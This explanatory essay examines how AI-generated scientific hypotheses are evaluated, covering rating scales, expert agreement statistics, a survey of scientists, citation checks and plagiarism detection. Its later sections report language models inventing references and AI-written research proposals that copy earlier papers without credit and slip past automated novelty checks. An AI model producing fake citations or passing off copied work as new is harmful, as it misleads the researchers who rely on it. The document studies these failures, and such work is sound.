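The ecologist's novelty rating falls by two points, although the specific version of the hypothesis is no less original than the vague one. She now understands the claim well enough to remember who has already made a similar one. High novelty scores for vague hypotheses are therefore suspect, and a rating form can guard against them by having raters name the closest earlier work they know.

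Making a hypothesis more specific doesn't always lower its novelty, since an unusual condition or mechanism can make a familiar idea new. Yang and colleagues report a score of 1.5 for the general claim that companies make more profit if they prioritise understanding their customers. The long hypothesis about marketing officers started from the same background passage and scored 4.

A specific hypothesis can't be more probable than a vaguer version of it, because whenever the specific one is true, the vague one is too. Raters may still find the specific one more believable, because the detail makes it sound carefully thought out. Lin and colleagues worried about a similar effect when they compared hypotheses from their pipeline with shorter ones from direct prompting. They asked four language models to score the ideas again while ignoring all implementation details, and the pipeline's ideas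 still scored significantly higher. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models could still see the details, so deleting them from the text would have been a stronger check.

The ecologist's scores average 3.0 for the vague version and 3.5 for the sharp one. If her form had covered only novelty, feasibility, probability and impact, as a rating form easily might, the vague version would average higher, 3.75 to 3.0, even though her opinion of the two hypotheses would be the same.

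An average also gives novelty the same weight as every other criterion. Yang and colleagues consider novelty more important than validness on their own scales, because a true but familiar hypothesis doesn't help a researcher, while a new one may still suggest something better even if it is false. Others could reasonably disagree, especially if each test takes a year of laboratory time.

The same problem arises when researchers compare whole systems. Rodríguez Álvarez avoids a single creativity score because a hypothesis can be novel but infeasible, or feasible but trivial. The paper does include a summary index, which multiplies four measures, and two versions of the system score almost the same on it, at 0.243 and 0.232. One version had no prompts to borrow perspectives from other fields. A language model judged all of its hypotheses feasible, and it scored 0.67 for the rarity of the disciplines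 it combined. The other version had those prompts and scored 0.85 for rarity, with 94% of its hypotheses judged feasible. A researcher who wants a safe project should choose the first version, and one who wants an unusual project should choose the second, but they couldn't tell this from the index.

### Labelled points and rankings

Labels on a scale's points make an average easier to interpret. In the study by Yang and colleagues, experts rated the full system 3.37 for helpfulness on average and a simple baseline 2.63. By the rubric, a typical hypothesis from the full system needed something between minor changes and major rebuilding. In the study by Sengupta and colleagues, the mean quality rating of 4.24 lies between a point with no label and "excellent", so it shows that the professors were pleased but not what they wanted to change.

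Raters can also leave parts of a long scale unused. One version of the instructions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, written for language models, tells the rater to give a 1 or a 9 whenever a hypothesis is clearly poor or excellent. This presumably keeps scores from bunching in the middle, but the rater still has to decide what counts as clearly poor or excellent.

In another version, the rater compares two hypotheses about the same research puzzle instead of scoring them, and picks the more novel one, or the more feasible or probable one. A strict rater and a generous one can make the same choice, so differences in strictness don't affect the result. But the result is only relative, so the better of two bad hypotheses still wins. Comparing every pair also becomes laborious, since eight hypotheses make 28 pairs for each quality.

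Yang and colleagues used a reasonable compromise between ranking and scoring. Their experts evaluated hypotheses in groups of eight, all from the same background passage, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. The experts could compare the eight, but still scored each one on the labelled scale. Unlike a ranking, these scores can show that all eight are poor.

### What does "88% novel" mean?

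Sengupta and colleagues built ExperiGen, a system that proposes hypotheses about a body of data, tests them on that data and revises them. They ran it on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes their mind, to find out what makes a counterargument persuasive. Five professors then rated five hypotheses each. In 22 of the 25 ratings, or 88%, the professor called the hypothesis strongly or moderately novel. (Sengupta and colleagues describe this as the first expert evaluation of machine-generated hypotheses, but Yang and colleagues had carried one out in 2023.)

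The 88% is hard to interpret because the professors rated no other hypotheses for comparison. Suppose they had also rated doctoral students' hypotheses about the same forum, in the same format and without knowing the source. ExperiGen would look far better than the students if 50% of those ratings had been "strongly" or "moderately" novel, but slightly worse if 95% had been. Either result is possible, because nobody knows how readily these five people call something moderately novel. Sengupta and colleagues compared ExperiGen with two older systems on how well the hypotheses predicted data, so they could have included those systems' hypotheses in the expert study too.

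The way the hypotheses were selected makes the 88% figure even harder to interpret. The ten hypotheses in the study were a random sample from a set that Sengupta and colleagues had already classed as novel. Across all their datasets, only about 40% of ExperiGen's statistically significant hypotheses were missing from the earlier literature. The 88% is therefore how often professors agreed that a hypothesis was novel after it had passed a novelty check, and the figure would probably be much lower for everything the system produces. The abstract also refers to 25 reviewed hypotheses, but there were 25 ratings of at most ten hypotheses.

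The professors also saw each hypothesis together with its experiment and results. One hypothesis was that appeals to evidence or personal experience work better when the original post makes claims about self-discipline or social norms. Below it, the professors could read that such appeals had raised the success rate on those posts from 10.1% to 19.3%. Showing the results suits a system whose output is a tested finding, but the ratings then mix the quality of the hypothesis with the strength of the result. A scientist deciding whether to test an assistant's proposal has no results yet.

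The professors recommended the hypothesis as a serious project for a graduate student in 76% of the 25 ratings. (The abstract gives 70%, but that can't be right, since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number.) Whether they would recommend the project is perhaps the more useful question, since it is close to the decision a laboratory has to make, but it also lacks a comparison.

Yang and colleagues had the kind of reference point that is missing here, because they had GPT-4 score the real hypotheses from 50 papers in leading social-science journals as well as their system's output. The system's hypotheses averaged 3.39 out of 5 for novelty, which would look mediocre if the published ones had not averaged 3.38. Human experts might have separated the two groups better than GPT-4 did, but readers can at least compare a 3.4 from GPT-4 with the score it gave published work.

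## How far do experts agree, and what sways their ratings?

An average novelty score of 3.4 doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. In the study by Yang and colleagues, about half of the 400 hypotheses had ratings from two experts. The two raters gave the same score only 30% of the time for validness, 34% for novelty and 36% for helpfulness. Yang and colleagues still describe the agreement as high, because they also calculated it with partial credit for near misses: 1 for identical scores, 0.75 for scores one point apart, 0.5 for two points, and so on. Calculated this way, agreement was between 0.76 and 0.79.

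Two people who never read the hypotheses could agree as well as the experts did. If each picked a rating of 2, 3 or 4 at random, they would match exactly 33% of the time and their average partial credit would be 0.78. The experts were probably not guessing, but their agreement figures can't rule it out.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it counts agreement that would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

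$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts compared AI research proposals with reference proposals and agreed about originality in 13 of 15 cases, or 86.7%. Kappa was 0.77, which implies chance agreement of about 43%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether criticisms made by human peer reviewers were correct. They agreed almost as often, in 84.7% of 568 cases, but kappa was only 0.12.

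The reason is that the experts considered nearly all the criticisms correct. A kappa of 0.12 implies chance agreement of about 83%, which is what happens if each expert calls roughly nine criticisms in ten correct. At those rates, when one expert called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a fifth of the time. So the 84.7% is accurate, but it would mislead anyone who wanted the experts to find the bad criticisms. (The 86.7% has a different weakness. With only 15 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.)

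In its basic form, kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as far apart as a 1 and a 5. For numerical scales, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the hypotheses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{hypotheses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{hypotheses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

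The three terms are the variation between hypotheses, the variation in how strict the raters are, and everything else. A second version leaves out the strictness term. Suppose Ana gives two hypotheses a 4 and a 3, while Ben, who is stricter, gives them a 2 and a 1. Their ICC is 0.2 with the strictness term and 1 without it. The second version is appropriate when every expert rates every hypothesis and only the ranking matters.

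The ICC also depends on which hypotheses the experts rate. If all of them are about equally good, the ICC will be low however careful the experts are, because there is little variation to detect. Adding a few absurd hypotheses would raise the ICC even if the experts' judgment did not improve.

### Agreement about ideas and about finished papers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 79 researchers review human and AI research ideas, using a form that explained each scale in detail. To measure agreement, they randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement should have been easier than usual, because the test left out the ideas that the first half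 rated in the middle.

By the same measure, Si and colleagues report 66.0% for papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, and 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2024. They explain the difference by saying that ideas are harder to judge than papers because there are no results to look at. That is probably right, but it may not explain the whole gap. Each idea had two to four reviewers, so when they were split into two groups, one group was often a single person, whereas the NeurIPS figure comes from comparing whole committees. Conference reviewers can also usually read each other's reviews and revise their scores, which may have raised the ICLR figure.

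*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) examines the same study's novelty scores for 98 of the ideas. Two reviewers of the same idea gave it the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. On average, they were 1.8 points apart on a ten-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to the ICC that works even when experts have rated different sets of ideas, was about 0.25.

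Experts agree more about finished papers, but the improvement is smaller than one might hope. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if both had decided at random, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. Half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

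The committees disagreed most about which papers were the best. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Similarly, if a laboratory asks a panel to pick the best five of a hundred hypotheses to test, a second panel might well pick a different five.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, calculated a similar figure from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one set of reviewers had scored two papers differently, a second set preferred the same paper 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers are probably somewhat more consistent than this, because the two scores in each comparison usually came from different people, so a strict reviewer could make a good paper look worse than a mediocre one.

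### What averaging raters buys

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average several of them. Suppose that the reliability of one rater is $r$, meaning that a fraction $r$ of the variation in that rater's scores reflects the hypotheses and the rest is error. Averaging the scores of $k$ raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the error by $k$, as long as the raters' errors are independent. The reliability of the average is therefore

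$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The table applies it to raters with a reliability of 0.2, which is close to the figures for novelty above, and to better ones with 0.4:

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average if one rater has 0.2 | If one rater has 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
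| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The first few raters improve reliability the most. Going from one rater to five raises it from 0.2 to 0.56, but reaching 0.8, a common target, takes 16. Few studies can find 16 specialists in the same narrow field, so it may be easier to improve the individual ratings, for instance with a clearer rubric. If each rater's reliability rose from 0.2 to 0.4, six raters would be enough to reach 0.8.

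Two to four reviewers rated each idea in the study by Si and colleagues. If one reviewer's novelty score has a reliability of about 0.25, the alpha in *Navigating Ideation Space*, the formula gives a reliability of 0.40 for the average of two reviewers' scores and 0.57 for the average of four. An idea's average novelty score in the Si study is therefore an uncertain guide to how another group of experts would have rated it.

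The conference figures allow a rough check of the formula. If scores follow a bell curve, 61.0% agreement on pairs of papers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers. The formula then predicts a reliability of 0.61 for the average of three reviewers. The two NeurIPS committees' average scores, nearly all based on at least three reviewers, had a correlation of about 0.58. The two figures come from different sets of papers, so the close match is partly luck, but the formula seems to give sensible answers.

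Averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share. If a whole field wrongly believes that a protein is irrelevant to a disease, 16 of its experts will reliably give low scores to a correct hypothesis about that protein.

Comparing two systems is easier than comparing two hypotheses, because errors also average out over the many hypotheses from each system. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists compare pairs of AI research ideas without knowing which systems had produced them. Two experts who saw the same pair gave the same verdict only 54% to 57% of the time. (This isn't directly comparable with the 56.1% above, because the experts could also call a tie, so guessing would not give 50%.) But the study collected more than 6,000 votes on 24 systems, or about 500 involving each system. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the ranking with a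 random half of the experts, its correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.98. That overstates the stability a little, because the full ranking includes the same half's votes. Comparing two separate halves would have been a stricter test. Still, a study can establish fairly well which of two assistants experts prefer, even if its scores are too unreliable for a scientist to use in choosing which hypothesis to test.

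### A survey of 6,749 scientists

Most of these figures come from computer science. Bao and colleagues surveyed scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and asked them to judge AI hypotheses about questions from their own recent papers. (*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, discussed earlier, has the same rating instructions.)

They began with 121,640 papers posted online since 2023. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, some factual background and the paper's hypotheses. In one example, the puzzle was why borrowers repay small loans more reliably when a whole group is liable for each member's debt, and the hypothesis was that group members watch and put pressure on each other. Software discarded any puzzle or background that gave away the paper's hypothesis.

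Next, 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. These models are now dated (the best known were GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1), so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the survey is still useful for studying the raters. Each scientist received five hypotheses, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. At least two came from models that reason at length before answering and at least two from models that don't.

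Participants first had to pass a comprehension check with three questions, one for each quality. The probability question asked them to choose between the hypothesis that exercise reduces the risk of heart disease and the hypothesis that drinking two litres of soda a day improves memory in older adults. Such questions catch people who haven't read the instructions, but they are too easy to ensure that two scientists mean the same thing by a rating of 6.

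The scientists then rated novelty, feasibility and probability from 1 to 9. After seeing all five hypotheses, they also rated how likely they were to study each one for a new paper, which Bao and colleagues treat as a measure of willingness to adopt it. The order of the questions and hypotheses was random. Bao and colleagues excluded scientists who no longer remembered their paper well and those who rushed through and gave the same score everywhere.

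Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Those who took part resembled those who didn't in career length, publications, citations and previous use of AI. But nobody knows whether the two groups had the same opinion of AI, which could easily affect both the decision to take part and the ratings. Some replies to the invitation were abusive and others enthusiastic.

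The ratings were not blind either, because the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI. Since one scientist normally rated each hypothesis, the survey can't show how far two experts would have agreed.

### What made scientists willing to adopt a hypothesis

Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average, so that generous and strict raters would not distort the results. The table shows how much willingness to adopt a hypothesis changed with each factor when the others stayed the same:

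| Difference | Change in willingness to adopt |
|---|---|
| One point more for probability | +0.31 |
| One point more for feasibility | +0.13 |
| One point more for novelty | +0.12 |
| 0.1 more similarity to the scientist's own hypotheses | +0.13 |
| A scientist at the top of the field for citations, not the bottom | −0.16 |
| A scientist in medicine, not social science | +0.23 |

Experts valued one point of probability more than two points of novelty. The preference for probable hypotheses was somewhat stronger in biology and medicine than in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments are expensive in the life sciences.

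The reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues seem to have had different priorities. Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). One likely reason is that they were judging proposals much as they would for a conference, whereas Bao and colleagues asked people what they would work on themselves. An expert may reasonably rate a risky idea highly without wanting to test it. Feasibility may also have mattered less because the ideas were new ways of prompting language models and needed few resources to test.

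Probability almost certainly explains more of the differences in willingness than similarity does, although Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single influence. Software calculates similarity from the two texts, and a score of 1 means they have the same content. Bao and colleagues base their claim on similarity's larger coefficient, 1.28 against 0.31 for probability. The two coefficients use different scales, since 1.28 is for a full unit of similarity, roughly the difference between an unrelated hypothesis and an identical one, while 0.31 is for one point of probability out of nine. A better comparison divides each coefficient by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, which gives about 52 for probability and 11 for similarity.

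Scientists also considered hypotheses like their own more probable and more feasible, but less novel. They may have good reason to consider them more probable. The researchers in the loan example, for instance, may have had data showing that group members do put pressure on each other, which would support a similar AI hypothesis. Scientists' greater willingness to adopt similar hypotheses, beyond what the ratings explain, looks more like partiality, although a familiar hypothesis may also suit a laboratory's equipment and skills.

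Senior scientists rated the quality of the hypotheses about the same as junior ones did, but were less willing to adopt them. Bao and colleagues attributed this to a dislike of AI. But every hypothesis in the survey came from AI, so the results can't show whether senior scientists were resisting AI or had enough projects already and would have turned down anyone's suggestions. Including a few hypotheses from human colleagues would have helped to settle this.

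The effect of seniority was also largely confined to social science. Going from the least to the most cited scientists in that field lowered willingness by 0.51 points, compared with about 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Among the least cited scientists, willingness did not differ significantly between fields. Social scientists also gave the AI hypotheses lower scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, so their reluctance may be partly a response to weaker hypotheses.

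### Are scientists good judges of hypotheses about their own work?

Bao and colleagues argue that the scientists who wrote a paper are the best informed and most motivated people to judge ideas that extend it. These scientists know which explanations they tried and abandoned. Many of those failures are never published, so an outside expert might give a high score to a hypothesis that the laboratory has already disproved.

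But these scientists have already committed themselves to an answer, and a rival hypothesis may imply that they overlooked something. In a separate survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, NeurIPS authors typically estimated that their papers had about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better about a third of the time, even though they knew the work well.

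It therefore makes sense to ask the two kinds of judge different questions. The scientist who posed the research question can best say whether a hypothesis is feasible in their laboratory and whether they would pursue it. Outside experts are better placed to judge its novelty and importance, since they have less stake in the answer. If both rate the same hypotheses, the difference between their scores gives some idea of how biased the scientist is.

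### Is disagreement noise or a real difference of view?

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all disagreement as error. Some of it is, because an expert who is tired or in a hurry may give a hypothesis a 3 today and a 5 next week. Researchers can measure this by asking experts to rate a few of the hypotheses again some weeks later. If the experts repeat their scores but still differ from each other, the disagreement has some other cause.

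Experts sometimes disagree because one knows the literature better. In 80 of the 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected, the reviewer linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. Suppose such a reviewer gives an idea a 2 for novelty, and another who has not seen those papers gives it a 7. The average of 4.5 is a poor summary, because the first reviewer is probably right. It would be better to show the second reviewer the papers and ask for a new score.

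Discussion can help with this, but it can also create agreement that exists only within the panel. For 24 of the NeurIPS papers, one committee unanimously wanted to accept the paper and the other unanimously wanted to reject it. The correlation between the two committees' scores barely rose, from 0.575 in the first reviews to 0.586 in the final ones, even though the reviewers had discussed the papers and read the authors' replies in between. A study should therefore collect independent scores before any discussion and calculate agreement from those.

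Other disagreements are about values. A biologist and a sociologist could give a hypothesis the same scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, and still disagree about whether to test it, because the biologist would lose a year on a failed experiment and the sociologist would lose a month. Adding raters would not resolve this disagreement, and averaging their scores could hide it. Two scores of 3 have the same average as a 1 and a 5, but a laboratory that can test hypotheses cheaply may have good reason to prefer the hypothesis that one rater gave a 5.

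## How is grounding in the literature checked?

Some disagreements between raters have a factual answer, which they can find in the literature. For example, experts can open the papers that an assistant cites and see whether they contain what the assistant claims. Checking a hypothesis's literature grounding involves three questions:

- Do the cited papers exist?
- Do they support the claims attached to them?
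- Has someone already published the hypothesis?

A single "grounding" score can hide a failure on any of these questions. For example, if an assistant took its hypothesis from a 2023 paper without mentioning that paper, but cited suitable sources for all the background, it would do perfectly on the first two questions and fail the third.

### Do the cited papers exist?

Early language models often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test by Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the fakes combined real authors with made-up titles, which makes them hard to spot at a glance.

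Software can now do much of this checking. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 gave as citations. Their program requests each page and, if the request fails, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. It counts the link as invented if there is no copy, since a copy would show that the page once existed. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% counted as invented.

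Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented links (13.3%) and gave the most links, about 113 per question. OpenAI's equivalent gave 41 per question, and only 3.5% counted as invented. The length of a reference list therefore doesn't show that it is reliable. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the rates of invented links may be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented.

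Failed links are fairly easy to fix. When three models could use the link checker to correct their answers, the share of failed links fell below 1% for all three (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). A smaller model kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

Models without web access still produce fake references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer open-weight models, all running offline. The newer models cited so much more that the number of fake references per answer rose in every pair, although the proportion of fakes clearly rose in only two. One possible explanation is that training with search tools teaches models to cite habitually, even when they cannot search.

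A working link is weak evidence of grounding in the literature, because it may lead to a different paper from the one named, or the named paper may report a different finding from the one attributed to it.

### Do the papers support the claims?

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for this:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

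$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{claims that need support}}$$

Suppose an assistant proposes the earlier hypothesis that red clover sets fewer seeds near lit street lamps, because moths circle the light instead of visiting flowers. It gives six background claims (the papers here are invented):

| Claim | What the assistant cites | Does the citation hold up? |
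|---|---|---|
| Moths gather at white LED lamps | A count of moths at such lamps | Yes |
| Moths visit red clover at night | A study with night cameras | Yes |
| Red clover needs those visits to set all its seeds | A study of bees on red clover | No |
| Another wildflower sets fewer seeds near lit lamps | A field experiment | Yes |
| Red clover flowers in July | A guide to wild plants | Yes |
| The light itself does not harm the plant's seeds | Nothing | No citation |

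Six claims need support, five have a citation, and four of those citations support their claims. Precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and recall is 4/6, or about 0.67.

Both measures are needed to catch the obvious ways to cheat. An assistant that cited every paper about moths after every claim could get high recall, but its precision would be very low. One that cited a single source sure to support its claim, and left five other claims without citations, would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.17. Liu, Zhang and Liang also combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 here.

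None of these numbers reflects how much each claim matters. The two unsupported claims in the table are the ones the hypothesis most depends on, since moths can't explain a loss of seeds if clover doesn't need moths. The scores would be the same if the assistant had failed to support the flowering date and the moths' attraction to LED lamps, which an ecologist could check in an evening. It would help to have an expert mark the essential claims before anyone calculates a score.

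Definitions of precision also differ when a citation supports only part of a claim. If one page shows that cycling is good for the heart and another shows that it lowers cholesterol, together they support a sentence claiming both, so Liu, Zhang and Liang count both citations. If one page supports the whole sentence and the other only half, Liu, Zhang and Liang count only the first. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) counts both even then, so the same text can have different precision under the two definitions.

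Someone also has to read the sources. Liu, Zhang and Liang employed 34 people to check answers from four AI search engines of early 2023, and found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Benchmarks now often use a language model for this. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific assistants, instructs the model to compare each claim with quotations from the cited paper. If only the title is available, the citation counts as supporting when the title suggests that the paper is relevant. A bee study called "Pollination and seed set in red clover" would pass under that rule, raising the assistant's precision to 1.

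### Following a chain of papers

Precision and recall treat each claim separately, but a hypothesis also needs its sources to fit together into an argument. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to check whether they do in medicine.

The training data consists of chains of papers. Each chain starts with a paper from a collection of clinical trials. Software finds papers that cited it within the next two years, and a larger language model scores each one as 0 (irrelevant to the cited paper), 1 (inspired by it) or 2 (dependent on its findings). The best-scoring paper becomes the next link, with some preference for highly cited work, and the search repeats until it reaches a recent year such as 2024. This produced 379 chains with an average of nine papers each.

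Vasu and colleagues then broke some of the chains on purpose. In the easier cases, they replaced up to half of the papers with irrelevant ones from the same years. In the harder cases, the chain changed direction partway through and stayed coherent from there. HypER learned to score single links, to tell sound chains from broken ones, and to name the papers where a chain broke. Given a chain that may contain irrelevant papers, it picks out the sound part, explains its reasoning and proposes a hypothesis. A doctor can then trace the argument back one paper at a time.

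Training made the model much better at recognising broken chains, raising its F1 score from 0.50 to 0.86 when it could also see the hypothesis that the chain was supposed to lead to. It was still poor at finding the break (0.30), which is what a doctor would most want to know. A standard measure of text similarity did not help, giving neighbouring papers an average of 0.988 in sound chains and 0.987 in broken ones. Papers on the same topic use similar language whether or not one builds on the other, which is also why the title rule in *AstaBench* is risky.

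The evidence that HypER's hypotheses are better grounded is weaker. Vasu and colleagues measured how faithfully its explanations reflected the papers in the chain. On sound chains, HypER scored 0.327 and the untrained model scored 0.305. This difference could easily be chance, because there were only 30 chains and the scores varied widely. The gain was clearer on the easier broken chains (0.364 against 0.303). The training labels are also uncertain, because the larger model agreed with a human expert on only about 63% of a sample of links.

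Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ScholarEval*, built a system that reviews a research idea instead of proposing one. It has two parts:

- *Soundness.* The system lists the methods in the idea and searches for papers that used something similar. It reads their methods and results, then writes up the evidence that each method will work, the evidence that it won't, and suggestions.
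- *Contribution.* The system lists the ways in which the idea is supposed to be new, such as its data or its theory. It collects related abstracts, adds papers that the closest ones cite, and compares the idea with each paper on each point.

An ecologist with the clover hypothesis might learn from the soundness part that nets over flowers also block some light, and from the contribution part that someone has already tried the experiment on another plant.

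None of ScholarEval's references were clearly dead links, compared with about 1% for OpenAI's deep research system and 14% to 23% for language models without search. Moussa and colleagues conclude that ScholarEval has also eliminated misattributed authors and misread sources, but a link test can't show that. They list citation accuracy among the things they found hard to score automatically.

The ScholarEval paper also tests whether the system's reviews raise the points that human reviewers raised. A language model scored, from 1 to 5, how well the reviews covered 1,076 comments that human reviewers had made on 117 ideas from existing papers in four fields. ScholarEval's best version averaged 2.77 and OpenAI's system 2.28, so both missed much of what the human reviewers had noticed. In a blind study with 18 experts and 46 ideas, the experts found 2.7 citations per ScholarEval review that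 they would use in their own research, compared with 1.1 for OpenAI's system.

Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that ScholarEval may misjudge a method that nobody has yet shown to work. They reply that most ideas have some precedent. That is true, but an assistant designed to find new hypotheses will propose ideas without precedent unusually often.

### Has someone already published it?

Proving that a hypothesis is new would require searching everything ever published, but one earlier paper is enough to prove that it isn't. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore told 13 researchers in language processing to presume that AI-written documents were plagiarised and to find the source. Most earlier studies had instead asked experts how novel an idea seemed.

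The experts examined 50 documents. For 36 of them, Gupta and Pruthi used the software from the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write five proposals on each of 12 topics that the experts knew well. The expert on each topic chose three to examine. The other 14 were showpieces that developers had already published: four proposals from the Si study and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up whole projects. Experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5, and Gupta and Pruthi emailed the authors of the supposed source whenever the score was 4 or 5. The final scores, in shortened form, were:

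| Score | Similarity to earlier work | Documents | Checked by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point for point | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method is a mixture of two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Fairly similar to some papers, but no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slightly similar | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%). Including six more whose source authors could not be reached brings the total to 36%. None of the documents credited their sources.

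One confirmed case was a proposal showcased in the Si study, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how sure a language model is of its answer. Each step matched a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun, but the terms were different. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the Si study did not notice the match, probably because they were asked to rate the proposal, not to look for its source.

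The automated checks had not noticed either. The Si software searches for similar papers and has a language model compare each with the proposal, but this removes only about 1% of proposals. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 real papers as new proposals, then measured how many of them each method caught:

| Method | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Language model, given the source paper | 89% |
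| Language model that searches for the source | 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 69% (GPT-4o) |
| Language model working from memory | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 33% (GPT-4o) |
| OpenScholar, a search system for scientific papers (36 proposals) | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 proposals) | 0% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. Every proposal in this test was a copy, so a checker that labelled every proposal plagiarised would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't measure how often these methods would mislabel an original idea as plagiarised.

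The 24% figure is also uncertain. Gupta and Pruthi recruited the experts through their own professional contacts, and with a sample of only 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Telling people to presume plagiarism also encourages them to find it. We can roughly estimate this effect from the table, where the six documents with checked scores of 3 or 2 had all started at 4 or 5. This means that when source authors replied, they rejected about a third of the accusations. If they would also have rejected a third of the six unconfirmed ones, the plagiarism rate would be about 32%. But experts with limited time will have missed some sources, which is why Gupta and Pruthi think their figures are probably too low.

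The study's most serious gap is that it included no proposals written by people. If the same experts had searched just as hard for the sources of 50 doctoral students' proposals, they would surely have found some overlap, but nobody knows how much. A score of 4 is also debatable evidence of plagiarism, since most human hypotheses combine earlier work too. Counting only the confirmed scores of 5 leaves seven near-copies among the 50 documents (14%), which is still a lot for documents that had passed the developers' own automated novelty checks. The rate may be quite different for the models of late 2026, but the method would work just as well on them.

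### Retrieve, re-rank, compare

If finding the earlier paper is the hard part, a better search should help. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built the Idea Novelty Checker on this principle. It works in three steps:

1. *Retrieve.* A language model turns the idea into keywords and possible titles and searches for them. The system also searches for passages that resemble the whole idea, which can find papers that use different keywords.
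2. *Re-rank.* The system converts the idea and each paper into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and keeps the 100 closest papers. A language model then picks the ten that best match the idea's field of application, purpose, mechanism and method of evaluation.
3. *Compare.* A language model reads the idea alongside the ten papers and 15 examples labelled by experts. It then calls the idea novel or not novel and gives reasons that refer to the papers.

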